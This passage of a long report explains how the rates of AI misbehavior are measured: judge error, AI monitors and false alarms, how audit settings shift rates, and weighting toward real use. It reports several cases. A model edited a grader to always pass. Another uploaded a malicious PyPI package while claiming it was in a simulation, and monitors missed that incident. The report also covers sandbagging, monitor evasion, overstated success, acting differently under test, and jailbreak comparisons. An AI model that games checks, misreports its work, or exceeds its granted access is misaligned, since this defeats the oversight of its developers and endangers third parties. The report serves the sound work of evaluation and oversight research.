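| Prediction-powered inference, 200 random readings | 0.80 |
| 200 random readings, without the judge | 0.56 |
| PPI++ with the best multiplier, 200 random readings | 0.49 |
| All flagged rollouts (about 5), plus 195 random unflagged ones | 0.40 |

The judge and the readers disagree on 0.62% of rollouts, almost exactly as often as the behavior occurs. Estimating the judge's error is therefore as hard as estimating the rate directly, and the plain correction also adds the noise in the judge's own rate. Lee and colleagues find the same limit for their method. By their formula, a judge that is right 99% of the time on both real and harmless cases improves on human readings alone only if the true rate is above about 1%.

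These formulas assume a large sample, but a random sample of 200 transcripts has a 28% chance of containing no real cases, which would make the judge's sensitivity impossible to estimate. A developer may therefore want to add known cases to the sample. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the share of real cases differs between the checked transcripts and the audit, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Adding known cases biases prediction-powered inference, which needs a random sample of the audit. Reading every flagged transcript and a random share of the others avoids both problems, and it is the best of the five methods for a rare behavior.

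### Auditing the logs of real agents

It becomes impractical for people to read the transcripts when they come from agents at work. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a dataset of agent logs in which people had labeled misbehavior, including reward hacking (cheating on the measure of success) and sandbagging (hiding abilities). METR's best AI monitors caught 80–90% of the bad runs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. METR notes that the dataset's natural examples of misbehavior are few and lack variety.

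Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran those tests in October with METR's monitors and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every model recognized one case in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the grader to always award a pass. The sandbagging figure is less informative about real agents, because researchers typically produced those cases by ordering a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the order from its reasoning.

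A false-alarm rate of 5% is ten times that of the developer's judge. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. This ratio depends on how common misbehavior is. An auditor that catches 95% of bad runs and has a 5% false-alarm rate would produce it if about 3% of runs were bad. If one run in 1,000 were bad, the same auditor would raise about 53 false alarms for each real catch. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe cases of monitor evasion in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of overstated success in a similar share. An auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate would have raised about 420 false alarms in those sessions, compared with at most about 170 real cases of either behavior.

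Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. Their conclusion about estimation holds for common behaviors. If the auditor with 95% detection has a false-alarm rate of 6% on new logs, but the developer corrects for 5%, a true rate of 20% would come out as 20.9%, which is a harmless error. A true rate of 1%, however, would come out as 2.1%. For rare misbehavior, an auditor like this is more useful for finding cases for people to check than for measuring a rate.

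### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

The usual way to save compute is to search in two stages. A fast filter discards most of the transcripts, and a better judge reads the rest. Anthropic did this in 2026 after discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet, although the models were told they had no access. The filter went through about 481 million transcripts, looking for traces of a live connection such as a web address or a public IP address, and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

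With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a judge would raise about 481,000 false alarms on the full collection but only about 9,200 on the filtered one. However, the scan can find only cases that both stages catch, so if each stage catches 90% of cases, the two together catch about 81%. The first stage could have removed even serious misconduct, such as an agent deleting its operator's local files, if it left no sign of internet access.

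Anthropic had already missed a case this way. It used AI agents to find transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet, and its first search covered the roughly 141,000 it believed met that condition. Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, one of which contained the fourth incident, and found them only while gathering material for METR.

The second stage can fail because the judge reads the target model's own account of events. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed this incident because they accepted the claim. When METR used AI agents to analyze about 1,300 transcripts from a hack involving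 the AI platform Hugging Face, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol would often adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, as Hall and Thompson report. A judge's sensitivity may therefore be much lower when the target model has convinced itself of a false claim than on ordinary test cases.

The scan found all four known incidents again, but this is only modest evidence that it would catch others. A scan that catches 47% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic had also already found these four, so they may be easier to detect than any that remain.

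## How the generator's settings change the rate

With a perfect judge and a million rollouts, the developer could estimate its audit rate almost exactly, but only for one audit distribution. The developer's choices determine that distribution, and Bloom's auditor is instructed to bring out the behavior. The elicitation rate therefore measures how often the target model misbehaves when a particular auditor is trying to make it misbehave.

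In the earlier invented example, a fifth of the audit scenarios involved a user deep in a delusion, and the audit rate was 1.0%. With the same target model, an auditor that wrote such scenarios 40% of the time would produce a rate of 1.75%, and one that wrote them 5% of the time would produce a rate of 0.44%.

Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute values of Petri's scores depend on how many of the seed instructions could plausibly bring out the behavior, which it calls "largely arbitrary."

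### Which model writes the scenarios

Gupta and colleagues tested how the scenario writer affects political bias. They had Bloom generate 100 single-turn questions, and another model classified each one by type, topic and political slant. They then changed one setting at a time and repeated every experiment three times.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions that asked for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did, and Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant.

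Adding two example questions, one from each side of American politics, made the generated questions more charged at both ends of the political spectrum. Giving the writer web access and pointing it to the two main parties' websites produced mostly neutral policy questions. Turning off the writer's extended reasoning spread the questions almost evenly across the spectrum.

Gupta and colleagues classified the questions but did not measure how a target model answered them, so the experiment doesn't show how much the settings would change a bias rate. The effect could be large for a model that handles neutral questions well and loaded ones badly. None of the settings produced many questions about cultural issues, so a model biased only on those issues would look neutral in every version of the audit, and a larger sample would not fix this.

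### Which model plays the user

Gupta and colleagues next used three of the models they had instructed to show unusual traits. Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each trait, four different models played the user, and Opus 4.1 judged all the transcripts. One trait was growing steadily more peppy during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the instructed model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model on the ten-point scale. With the other three playing the user, the gap was about six points.

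The scenarios, target models and judge were the same each time, so the difference came from how the auditor ran the conversation. A developer who had used only GPT-5 would have concluded that a model instructed to become ever more cheerful was close to normal. Gupta and colleagues' impression, though, was that GPT-5 was the best auditor at simulating complex technical environments, while Opus 4.1 was the best at drawing out behavior in conversation.

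This result limits what the full test of ten traits can validate. Bloom told nine of the ten instructed models apart from ordinary ones, but it used Opus 4.1 as the auditor. The test was also easier than a real audit, because Gupta and colleagues gave each instructed model the same description of the trait that they put in Bloom's seed. A developer who audits for delusional sycophancy has to guess what form it will take. The shared description may be why example transcripts did not noticeably widen the gaps in this test.

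The ordinary models' results also show why the test can't validate an absolute rate. In Bloom's report on one ordinary model, 14% of rollouts were labeled as research sandbagging (deliberately doing worse work on AI safety research), although nobody had instructed the model to do this. The 14% could reflect a real tendency, an auditor that pushed hard, or a judge that mistook poor code for sabotage. Comparing the ordinary model with the instructed one can't show which explanation is right.

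Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found even larger effects with newer models. They ran Petri on coding tasks with two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two target models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5. In some runs they gave the auditor a real codebase as inspiration, a method other researchers had found makes tests more realistic. In others they gave the auditor transcripts of the target model taking a related benchmark. Each average came from about 20 rollouts, which three judges scored from 1 to 10.

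When Grok 4.5 was both auditor and target, the average reward-hacking score was 4.8 with no extra material, 1.3 with the codebase and 9.1 with the transcripts. Slater and colleagues had included the benchmark's abstract to explain the transcripts, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. When they switched to another team's instructions for the same behavior, the transcripts had no effect.

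Changing the auditor's materials also changed the comparison between target models. These are the average scores for sycophancy, which here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user:

| Auditor | Extra material | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codebase | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | None | 7.40 | 2.35 |
| Grok 4.5 | Codebase | 6.50 | 2.80 |

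With no extra material, DeepSeek looked worse than Grok 4.5 under both auditors, by about 2.4 points under one and 5.1 under the other. When GPT-5.6 Sol audited with the codebase, Grok 4.5 looked worse by 0.9 points. The intervals for the two models' averages in that audit overlap, so the codebase may have closed the gap without reversing it.

### Examples, conversation length and reasoning effort

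Gupta and colleagues also checked whether settings change the order of models. They measured self-preferential bias in four Claude models, varying one setting at a time, and used Kendall's W to measure how well the resulting rankings agreed. W is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every setting and 0 if the rankings show no agreement. The p-value is the chance that random rankings would agree at least as well.

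| Setting | Values tried | Kendall's W | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example transcripts in the seed | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Maximum conversation length | 1, 2, 5 and 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Auditor's reasoning effort | Four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Adding one example transcript raised the rates of self-preference, and further examples of the same kind added little. In the examples, the target model was asked to pick the best of several options, one labeled as its own work. Without examples, Opus 4.1 tended to write subtler tests. In one such test, the target ranked three anonymous research abstracts, including one that described a training method similar to Claude's. Both kinds of test are reasonable ways to measure self-preference, but they give different rates.

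The auditor can stop before the turn limit. In 45% of runs with a 25-turn limit, it stopped because it judged too early that the behavior had appeared. Stopping early also prevents the target model from reconsidering a biased answer.

Gupta and colleagues describe the rankings as mostly robust to examples and length, and more sensitive to reasoning effort. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model under nearly all settings, and that alone can produce W values as high as the observed 0.66 and 0.63. If one of four models always ranks last and the other three fall in a random order each time, W averages about 0.7. The observed values are therefore good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was less biased than the others, but hardly any evidence about the order of the other three.

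Even Sonnet 4.5's position was less consistent across reasoning-effort levels. If one of four models is alone in last place at every level, W is at least 0.6. W was 0.38, so Sonnet 4.5 must have tied for last or ranked higher at one level or more.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found the same pattern across 12 versions of the judge's prompt. The safest and least safe of six models kept their ranks, while models in the middle sometimes swapped. The study reused one fixed set of answers from the target models, so its rankings had fewer ways to change than in a Bloom audit.

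### The best of several attempts

Some tests run each scenario several times and keep only the worst result. In *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a small open-weight model had an average behavior score of 23.5% on 100 scenarios with one try each, and 51.0% on the same scenarios when only the worst of several tries counted. The second figure estimates how badly the model behaves on the worst of several tries, not how often it misbehaves.

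Models A and B from earlier, which both have an ordinary rate of 1%, show the difference for flagged rollouts. If the tester keeps the worst of ten attempts for each scenario, Model A's rate stays at 1% because all its failures come from a few bad scenarios, while Model B's rises to 9.6% because it can fail in any scenario.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, had compared success rates based on different numbers of responses per prompt. One study reported an 89% success rate for its new method and 31% for an older one. But it counted the new method as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the older method had one response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392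 tries 98% of the time.

In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 models under 49 settings that varied the randomness of the output. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with randomness. More randomness gave many previously safe prompts a small chance of success and lowered the chance for others, which left the average about the same.

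A developer can switch from the rate per run to the rate per scenario without noticing. According to Meridian Labs, when each scenario is run several times, the current version of Bloom reports the average score by default, and a single option makes it report the maximum instead. With 60 scenarios run five times each, using the maximum would change the developer's 1.0% to the rate per scenario calculated earlier, 1.7% or 5.0%.

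The maximum can also apply within a conversation. In a Petri audit described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the judge scored each conversation by its worst behavior. Under that rule, adding turns can never lower a conversation's score, even if the target model corrects itself.

In adaptive search, Petri's auditor chooses each new approach after seeing how the last one failed. The share of successful searches estimates the chance that this auditor finds the behavior within its allowed number of attempts. This share is useful to a developer worried about persistent attackers, but it can be high for a model that rarely misbehaves in ordinary conversations. The developer can get an ordinary rate by scoring only the first attempt at each scenario, before any rollback.

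### Tuning the seed

Developers rarely use the first seed they write. Gupta and colleagues recommend generating a small sample, reading it, and revising the settings and prompts before a full run. Meridian Labs suggests editing the scenarios by hand, and Anthropic advises testing draft instructions on several models and dropping the instructions that are unlikely to be informative. Such revision and filtering is sensible for building a working test, but it selects for seeds that produce the behavior.

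Part of the effect is due to luck. Suppose the developer tries ten seeds with 50 rollouts each, and every seed has a true audit rate of 1%. On average, the seed with the most flags will show a rate of 3.5%. A fresh run of 300 rollouts with that seed would remove this error.

A fresh run removes only part of the effect. If the ten seeds' true audit rates range from 0.1% to 5%, the developer will probably choose a seed near the top. The new rollouts will then correctly estimate a rate of perhaps 4% for that seed, although most of the seeds the developer considered reasonable would have given much lower rates. Readers can see the effect of this choice only if the developer publishes the number of seeds it tried and their pilot results.

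Selecting scenarios can also skew comparisons between models. Anthropic says it is sometimes helpful to try draft instructions on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If a test includes scenarios because an older model failed them, this will inflate that model's measured rate of misbehavior, and newer models will seem to have improved more than they have.

A developer who wants a low rate could also tune the settings the other way, by choosing a weak auditor or by stopping revisions once the flags disappear. The report would look the same as one from an honest audit unless it named the auditor and included the seed.

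### Dropping unrealistic transcripts

Developers can use the judge's secondary scores to discard poor tests. Gupta and colleagues took 150 rollouts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and removed transcripts that scored 7 or more for unrealism, invalidity or evaluation awareness (the model recognizing that it is being tested). The rate of self-preferential bias rose slightly, because the model had shown less bias in the removed transcripts.

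The same filter could raise or lower the developer's 1.0% rate. If it removed 60 unflagged transcripts, the rate would become 3 ÷ 240, or 1.25%. If one of those 60 were flagged, the rate would be 2 ÷ 240, or 0.83%.

If the developer filters out unrealistic tests after the rollouts, the judge's view of whether a test was realistic can depend on what the target model did, because the judge reads the whole transcript. The filter can also make comparisons between models uneven. In Bloom's published benchmark, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly showed signs of recognizing the tests. Filtering out transcripts with those signs would remove mainly those four models' transcripts, so the models would no longer be compared on the same situations. The developer can avoid both problems by deleting unrealistic scenarios before any target model sees them, or by reporting the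 rate with and without the filter.

Making scenarios more realistic can also change the rate. When Anthropic rewrote Petri's instructions and added a filter on the auditor's messages, rates of misbehavior stayed broadly similar for most models, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and sat among mundane material. Slater and colleagues suggest two explanations for the drop in reward hacking when the auditor had a real codebase. The codebase may have limited the auditor's freedom to design a tempting scenario, or the target may cheat less when a task looks real. The first explanation would mean that the codebase made the test weaker, and the second that the lower rate is closer to the rate in real use.

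### Rates as relative measures

Defenders of these rates usually argue that they are useful for comparing models, not as absolute measurements. Anthropic, for example, describes Petri's scores as primarily meaningful in relative terms. On this view, the comparison is fair even if the level of temptation is arbitrary, because it affects every model that takes the same test.

The evidence supports this when the models differ a lot. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to rank four Claude models on self-preferential bias, and the order matched the one from a separate test in Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5. They had given Bloom examples modeled on that test, so this was a replication, not an independent check. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. Its audit used Norwegian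 safety scenarios and separated the two groups well with every reliable combination of auditor and judge.

The argument is weaker for closer comparisons. Gautam and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores each part of the audit explained after accounting for the other parts. The target model explained the most (0.52), followed by the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25). These figures can add up to more than 1. They argue that much of the judge's effect disappears when a tester subtracts one model's score from another's, because a harsh judge is harsh on both. The auditor's effect doesn't disappear in the same way, because a different auditor can find weaknesses in one model that it doesn't find in another, as in Slater and colleagues' sycophancy scores.

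A stronger auditor isn't always better for comparisons, either. When Gautam and colleagues used a GPT-5 model as the auditor, it lowered the safe models' scores so much that the differences between them largely disappeared. Kaur's calculations show why this loses information. In the earlier example, one failure of an attack that worked on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones divided the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. If the attack still worked on 90% of dangerous models but also on 85% of acceptable ones, five failures in a row would divide the odds by only about 7.6.

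Models tested with the same seed can still get different tests, because both the scenarios and the auditor's messages can differ. For single-turn tests, Gupta and colleagues provide a fixed version that gives every model identical prompts. In longer conversations, the developer can reuse the scenarios, but the later turns will still differ.

Almost all of this evidence comes from common behaviors. Slater and colleagues tried more sophisticated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, in a pilot but left them out of the main study because they were so rare. Settings may matter even more for rare behaviors, since a few kinds of scenario can account for most of the failures, but an audit of ordinary size would probably be too small to show it. Suppose the developer reruns its audit with a second auditor and gets 9 flags in 300 instead of 3. Even if both auditors had the same underlying rate, the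 12 flags would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time.

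## From the audit's situations to real use

The developer's settings determine which situations appear in the audit, and so they affect the measured rate. If the developer knew how common each situation is in the audit and in real use, it could correct for this by weighting each rollout by the ratio of its situation's frequency in real use to its frequency in the audit.

The multiplier is the importance weight, w(s) = d(s) ÷ q(s), which is the situation's share of real use divided by its share of the audit. With it,

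deployment rate = Σ q(s) × w(s) × p(s).

The q(s) cancels, leaving Σ d(s) × p(s), the deployment rate defined earlier. The weighted sum is also an average over audit scenarios, so the developer can estimate it by adding up the weights of the flagged audit rollouts and dividing by the total number of audit rollouts.

In the earlier invented example, users deep in a delusion made up 20% of the audit but only 0.01% of real conversations, so their weight is 0.0005. Passing remarks about an odd belief made up 80% of the audit and 1% of real conversations, so their weight is 0.0125. One flag from a passing remark counts as much as 25 flags from deep delusions. The weighted average is about 3 in 100,000, as before.

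The identity has three premises:

- The developer knows the weights.
- Every situation that arises in real use can arise in the audit.
- In any given situation, the target model behaves the same way in the audit as in real use.

Statisticians call it "covariate shift" when the frequency of situations changes but behavior in each situation does not. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) assumes covariate shift to score models on the mix of situations they meet in deployment. An ordinary Bloom audit can violate all three premises.

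### Unknown weights

Bloom's auditor writes its scenarios as free text, and nobody knows how likely it was to write a particular one, such as a scenario about a telepathic dog. How often such a scenario occurs in real use is also uncertain. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that writing down a probability distribution for users' inputs does not show that future conversations will follow it. What people type depends on the model's replies, the interface and the work they are doing.

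The mix of questions a user asks can affect accuracy more than the choice of model does. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a case in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see about 87% correct answers, while a user with the reverse ratio would see about 59%.

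An error in a situation's weight causes a proportional error in its contribution to the estimated deployment rate. If deep delusions make up 0.05% of real conversations instead of the assumed 0.01%, their true contribution is five times the estimate, and running more rollouts would not reveal the mistake.

### Situations the audit can't produce

Suppose a model starts to endorse delusions only after the tenth turn of a conversation, and the seed limits conversations to five turns. The longer conversations have q(s) = 0, so they are never sampled and no weighting can include them. The weighted estimate in effect counts them as safe, so it is too low.

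A gap in the audit's coverage is harmless if the behavior cannot occur there. In the invented example, 98.99% of real conversations fall outside the audit, and the table gives them a failure probability of zero. The calculation is valid only because of that zero, which a real developer would have to justify.

Li and colleagues' bound on unseen failures also works with weighted tests. To limit the weights, they propose drawing a fixed share of tests from the real distribution and letting the tester choose the rest freely. If a tenth of the tests come from real use, no situation can have a weight above 10, because each one is at least a tenth as likely to appear in the audit as in real use. This requires access to real conversations, which outside testers rarely have.

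### A model that acts differently under test

Weights correct for how often a situation comes up, but they can't correct for a model that responds to it differently in a test. Suppose the target model recognizes 60% of the audit's scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but suspects nothing in real use. If it fails in 10% of all rollouts, it would fail in 25% of the same situations in real use. The audit can also overestimate the failure rate. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

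A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A request to sabotage a safety project, for example, might look like a test wherever the model receives it. If the same tasks arise in real use, the model will be just as suspicious there, so the test still represents its behavior. The test may misrepresent real use if the model is suspicious only because of the test environment.

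A developer can look for this by comparing how often the model mentions being tested during the audit with how often it does so in real traffic, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for its safety evaluations. A large gap is a warning, but a small gap is weaker evidence that the problem is absent, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

A simulated environment can change a model's behavior even if the model does not detect the simulation. Williams and colleagues reran real conversations with a new model and predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but later found 35.2. The prediction was too low largely because the rerun did not faithfully reproduce the real environment.

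### Three flags, sorted by situation

The developer can't weight individual scenarios, but it may be able to weight broad types of scenario, which statisticians call strata. Suppose the developer sorts its 300 rollouts by type and finds that the three flagged rollouts all involve users deep in a delusion. This type makes up 30 rollouts, or 10% of the audit, but 0.01% of real use.

| Scenario type | Rollouts | Flagged | Share of real use | Estimated contribution per 100,000 conversations | Upper limit on contribution |
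|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User deep in a delusion | 30 | 3 | 0.01% | 1 | 10, if every such conversation failed |
| Everything else | 270 | 0 | 99.99% | 0 | 1,100, by the rule of three |

Weighting lowers the estimated rate from 1.0% (three flags in 300 rollouts) to 0.001%, but it lowers the one-sided 95% upper limit only from 2.6% to 1.1%. All three flags came from 30 rollouts that now have almost no weight, so the limit depends almost entirely on the other rollouts, which were ordinary conversations with no flags. These 270 conversations are too few to rule out a failure rate of 1% in ordinary use.

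Even the 1.1% is optimistic, because the 270 rollouts are not a fair sample of everything else. The auditor wrote their scenarios to bring out delusional sycophancy, while most real users want help with tasks such as coding or writing a cover letter. Weighting by stratum is valid only if the audit's scenarios in each stratum resemble real conversations in that stratum.

Narrower strata can lower the upper limit without new rollouts. Suppose all 270 rollouts involve a passing remark about an odd belief, and such remarks occur in 1% of real conversations. The upper limit for this stratum is then 1.1% of 1%, or 11 per 100,000 conversations. Adding the 10 for deep delusions gives 21, about 50 times lower than before. The whole reduction comes from assuming that a model can't encourage a delusion in the other 98.99% of conversations. That assumption is plausible for this behavior but would be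 much harder to defend for deception, which can occur in almost any conversation.

### Where to spend tests

More rollouts with deeply deluded users could lower the developer's limit of 1,110 per 100,000 by at most 10. Increasing the rollouts in the other stratum tenfold, to 2,700, would cut that stratum's share of the limit from 1,100 to about 110, provided none showed misbehavior. Cutting that share to 1 per 100,000, the estimated contribution of deep delusions, would take about 300,000 rollouts without misbehavior.

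If the developer has a rough idea of the failure probabilities, it can do better than imitate real use. For independent rollouts, the variance of the weighted estimate is

[Σ d(s)² × p(s) ÷ q(s) − (deployment rate)²] ÷ n,

and it is smallest when the audit produces each situation in proportion to d(s) × √p(s). A situation deserves more tests if it is common, and also, but less strongly, if it often causes failures. In the invented example, where p(s) is 4% for deep delusions and 0.25% for passing remarks, the best mix is about 4% deep delusions and 96% passing remarks.

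| Source of the rollouts | Rollouts needed to estimate 2.9 per 100,000 within ±50% |
|---|---|
| Random real conversations | 552,000 |
| The audit's mix (20% deep delusions, 80% passing remarks) | 6,000 |
| The best mix (4% and 96%) | 5,100 |

The audit's mix is far from real use, yet it needs about 90 times fewer rollouts than random conversations and almost as few as the best mix. Nearly all of this reduction comes from skipping the 98.99% of conversations that can't fail. A developer can therefore estimate a deployment rate from unrepresentative situations, as long as they know the weights. Without the weights, the same 6,000 rollouts would give only an audit rate.

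Before release, though, the developer often has to guess the mix of situations in real use. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) shows that the best test plan for one mix can perform badly under another, and recommends a plan that does reasonably well across the plausible mixes.

A test plan that is good at finding failures can also mislead a developer about which ones to fix. Zhao illustrates this with an old study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. In the invented audit, likewise, eliminating every failure with deeply deluded users would cut the failure rate in deployment by only about a seventh.

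### Giving the generator known probabilities

Software engineers have long planned tests around expected use. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), Musa described the operational profile, a list of everything a system does with the probability of each operation. In his worked example of a call-forwarding service, from *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (1999), incoming faxes account for 15% of operations, so they receive 15% of the test cases. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he suggests taking the probabilities from an earlier release, a similar product or the business case, and argues that even a profile with errors is much better than none. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models, defining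 a model's reliability as its chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated profile.

A language model that invents scenarios has no such list, but a developer could supply one in several ways.

With quotas, the developer fixes the scenario categories in advance and tells the auditor how many scenarios to write in each. The quotas don't have to match real use, because the developer knows them and can correct for the difference by weighting the results. For example, a rollout gets a weight of 0.03 if its category makes up a third of the audit but 1% of real use. The auditor still chooses freely within each category, so its habits can distort the result for that category.

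**Classifying real traffic.** The developer runs one classifier over the audit scenarios and a random sample of real conversations, then weights each category by its share of the real conversations divided by its share of the scenarios. This can be done after the audit, but the weights are unreliable for rare categories. A category with a 0.01% share would appear about ten times in 100,000 conversations, and a count of ten could come from a true share between about half and nearly twice that size. False alarms cause larger errors, as they do with a judge. If the classifier wrongly puts 0.1% of other conversations into the category, the developer will overstate its contribution elevenfold.

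A program can make the random choices in a scenario instead of a language model, and store the probability of each one. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes usage models that represent use as a chain of states with a set probability for each step. In an audit, the program might decide that a user mentions a belief, asks for advice and then rejects a correction, and the auditor would write the dialogue. The probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the audit makes users reject a correction half the time and real users do so 5% of the time, that step multiplies the scenario's weight in the estimate by 0.1.

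The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses recorded selection probabilities to measure what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Violations are rare, so a random sample would contain very few. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A language model labels the selected items, and the estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. If two posts have the same number of views but one is ten times as likely to be selected, that post counts a tenth as much. A small constant added to the risk score keeps every item's chance above zero.

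In three policy areas, the system found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed correct to within 0.3%, but the intervals became up to 63% wider. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because each item's selection probability is known.

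Tilting the sample too far toward risky items also reduces precision. With 10,000 labels, sampling in proportion to the score made the interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because violations with low scores almost never entered the sample and each one that did carried an enormous weight. Dobi and colleagues recommend the mildest tilt that finds enough violations.

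Pinterest satisfies all three premises. It logs every view, so it knows the real frequencies. Every item can enter the sample. Sampling a post does not change it, whereas a language model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Rare and severe failures

Weighting by frequency turns the developer's three flags into a rate of 1 in 100,000, even if each flagged conversation would have pushed a sick person deeper into psychosis. Jones and colleagues point out that for high-stakes risks a single failure can be catastrophic. Williams and colleagues consider traditional stress tests crucial for risks too rare to show up in a sample of traffic. One could conclude that severity should decide which stress-test results matter, regardless of frequency.

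But severity doesn't replace frequency, because the harm to expect from a model depends on both:

expected harm per conversation = Σ d(s) × p(s) × h(s),

where h(s) is the harm from a failure in situation s. Engineers have long set targets this way. A software course at RIT, the Rochester Institute of Technology, teaches a table of Musa's in which a failure that costs $1,000 may happen once in 1,000 hours, and one that kills hundreds of people and costs over $1 billion may happen once in a billion. Multiplying cost by frequency gives about $1 an hour in both cases.

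In the invented example, deep delusions cause 0.4 failures per 100,000 conversations and passing remarks cause 2.5. If a failure with a deeply deluded user does more than about six times as much harm as one after a passing remark, deeply deluded users account for most of the expected harm. If it does 100 times as much, they account for 94% of it. Harm also multiplies each situation's share of the best mix of tests, so in the 100-times case deep delusions go from 4% of the tests to 80%. Severity can therefore justify a stress test that looks heavily skewed, within the same formula.

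Musa's own profile needed this adjustment. Recovery from a hardware failure had a probability of one in a million, so a plan of 500 test cases based on frequency alone would almost certainly have left it out. Musa therefore allotted tests by how critical an operation was as well as how often it occurred. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends something similar for language model benchmarks, weighting scenarios by both use and stakes and reporting tail risks separately. Zhao's illustrative standard for a customer-support model limits only serious failures, requiring the 95% upper bound on their rate to be below 2.5% of billing conversations. A developer could meet it with 119 billing conversations drawn from real use, none of which contained a serious failure.

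The formula is least useful for the most extreme harms, where the developer may know neither d(s) nor h(s) to within a factor of 1,000, so their product could be off by many orders of magnitude. It also treats the frequency of each situation as fixed, which is reasonable for deluded users but not for attackers. Once a prompt that makes a model help with a weapon spreads, a situation that almost never occurred before release could become common within days. For misuse, the failure rate within the stratum, such as the 10% in the developer's 30 rollouts, is more informative than the weighted rate.

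## Forecasts checked against real traffic

A developer with a model already in service can take test situations from recent conversations instead of inventing them. Each situation turns up in those conversations about as often as it does in real use, so the developer doesn't have to guess how common it is. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a test of this approach on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They forecast how often each new model would misbehave and compared the forecasts with what the models did after release.

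### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The tester picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message (the prefix), and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the tester's list.
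4. A judge checks every reply for each kind on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge, with the same instructions, checks a sample of the new model's real replies.

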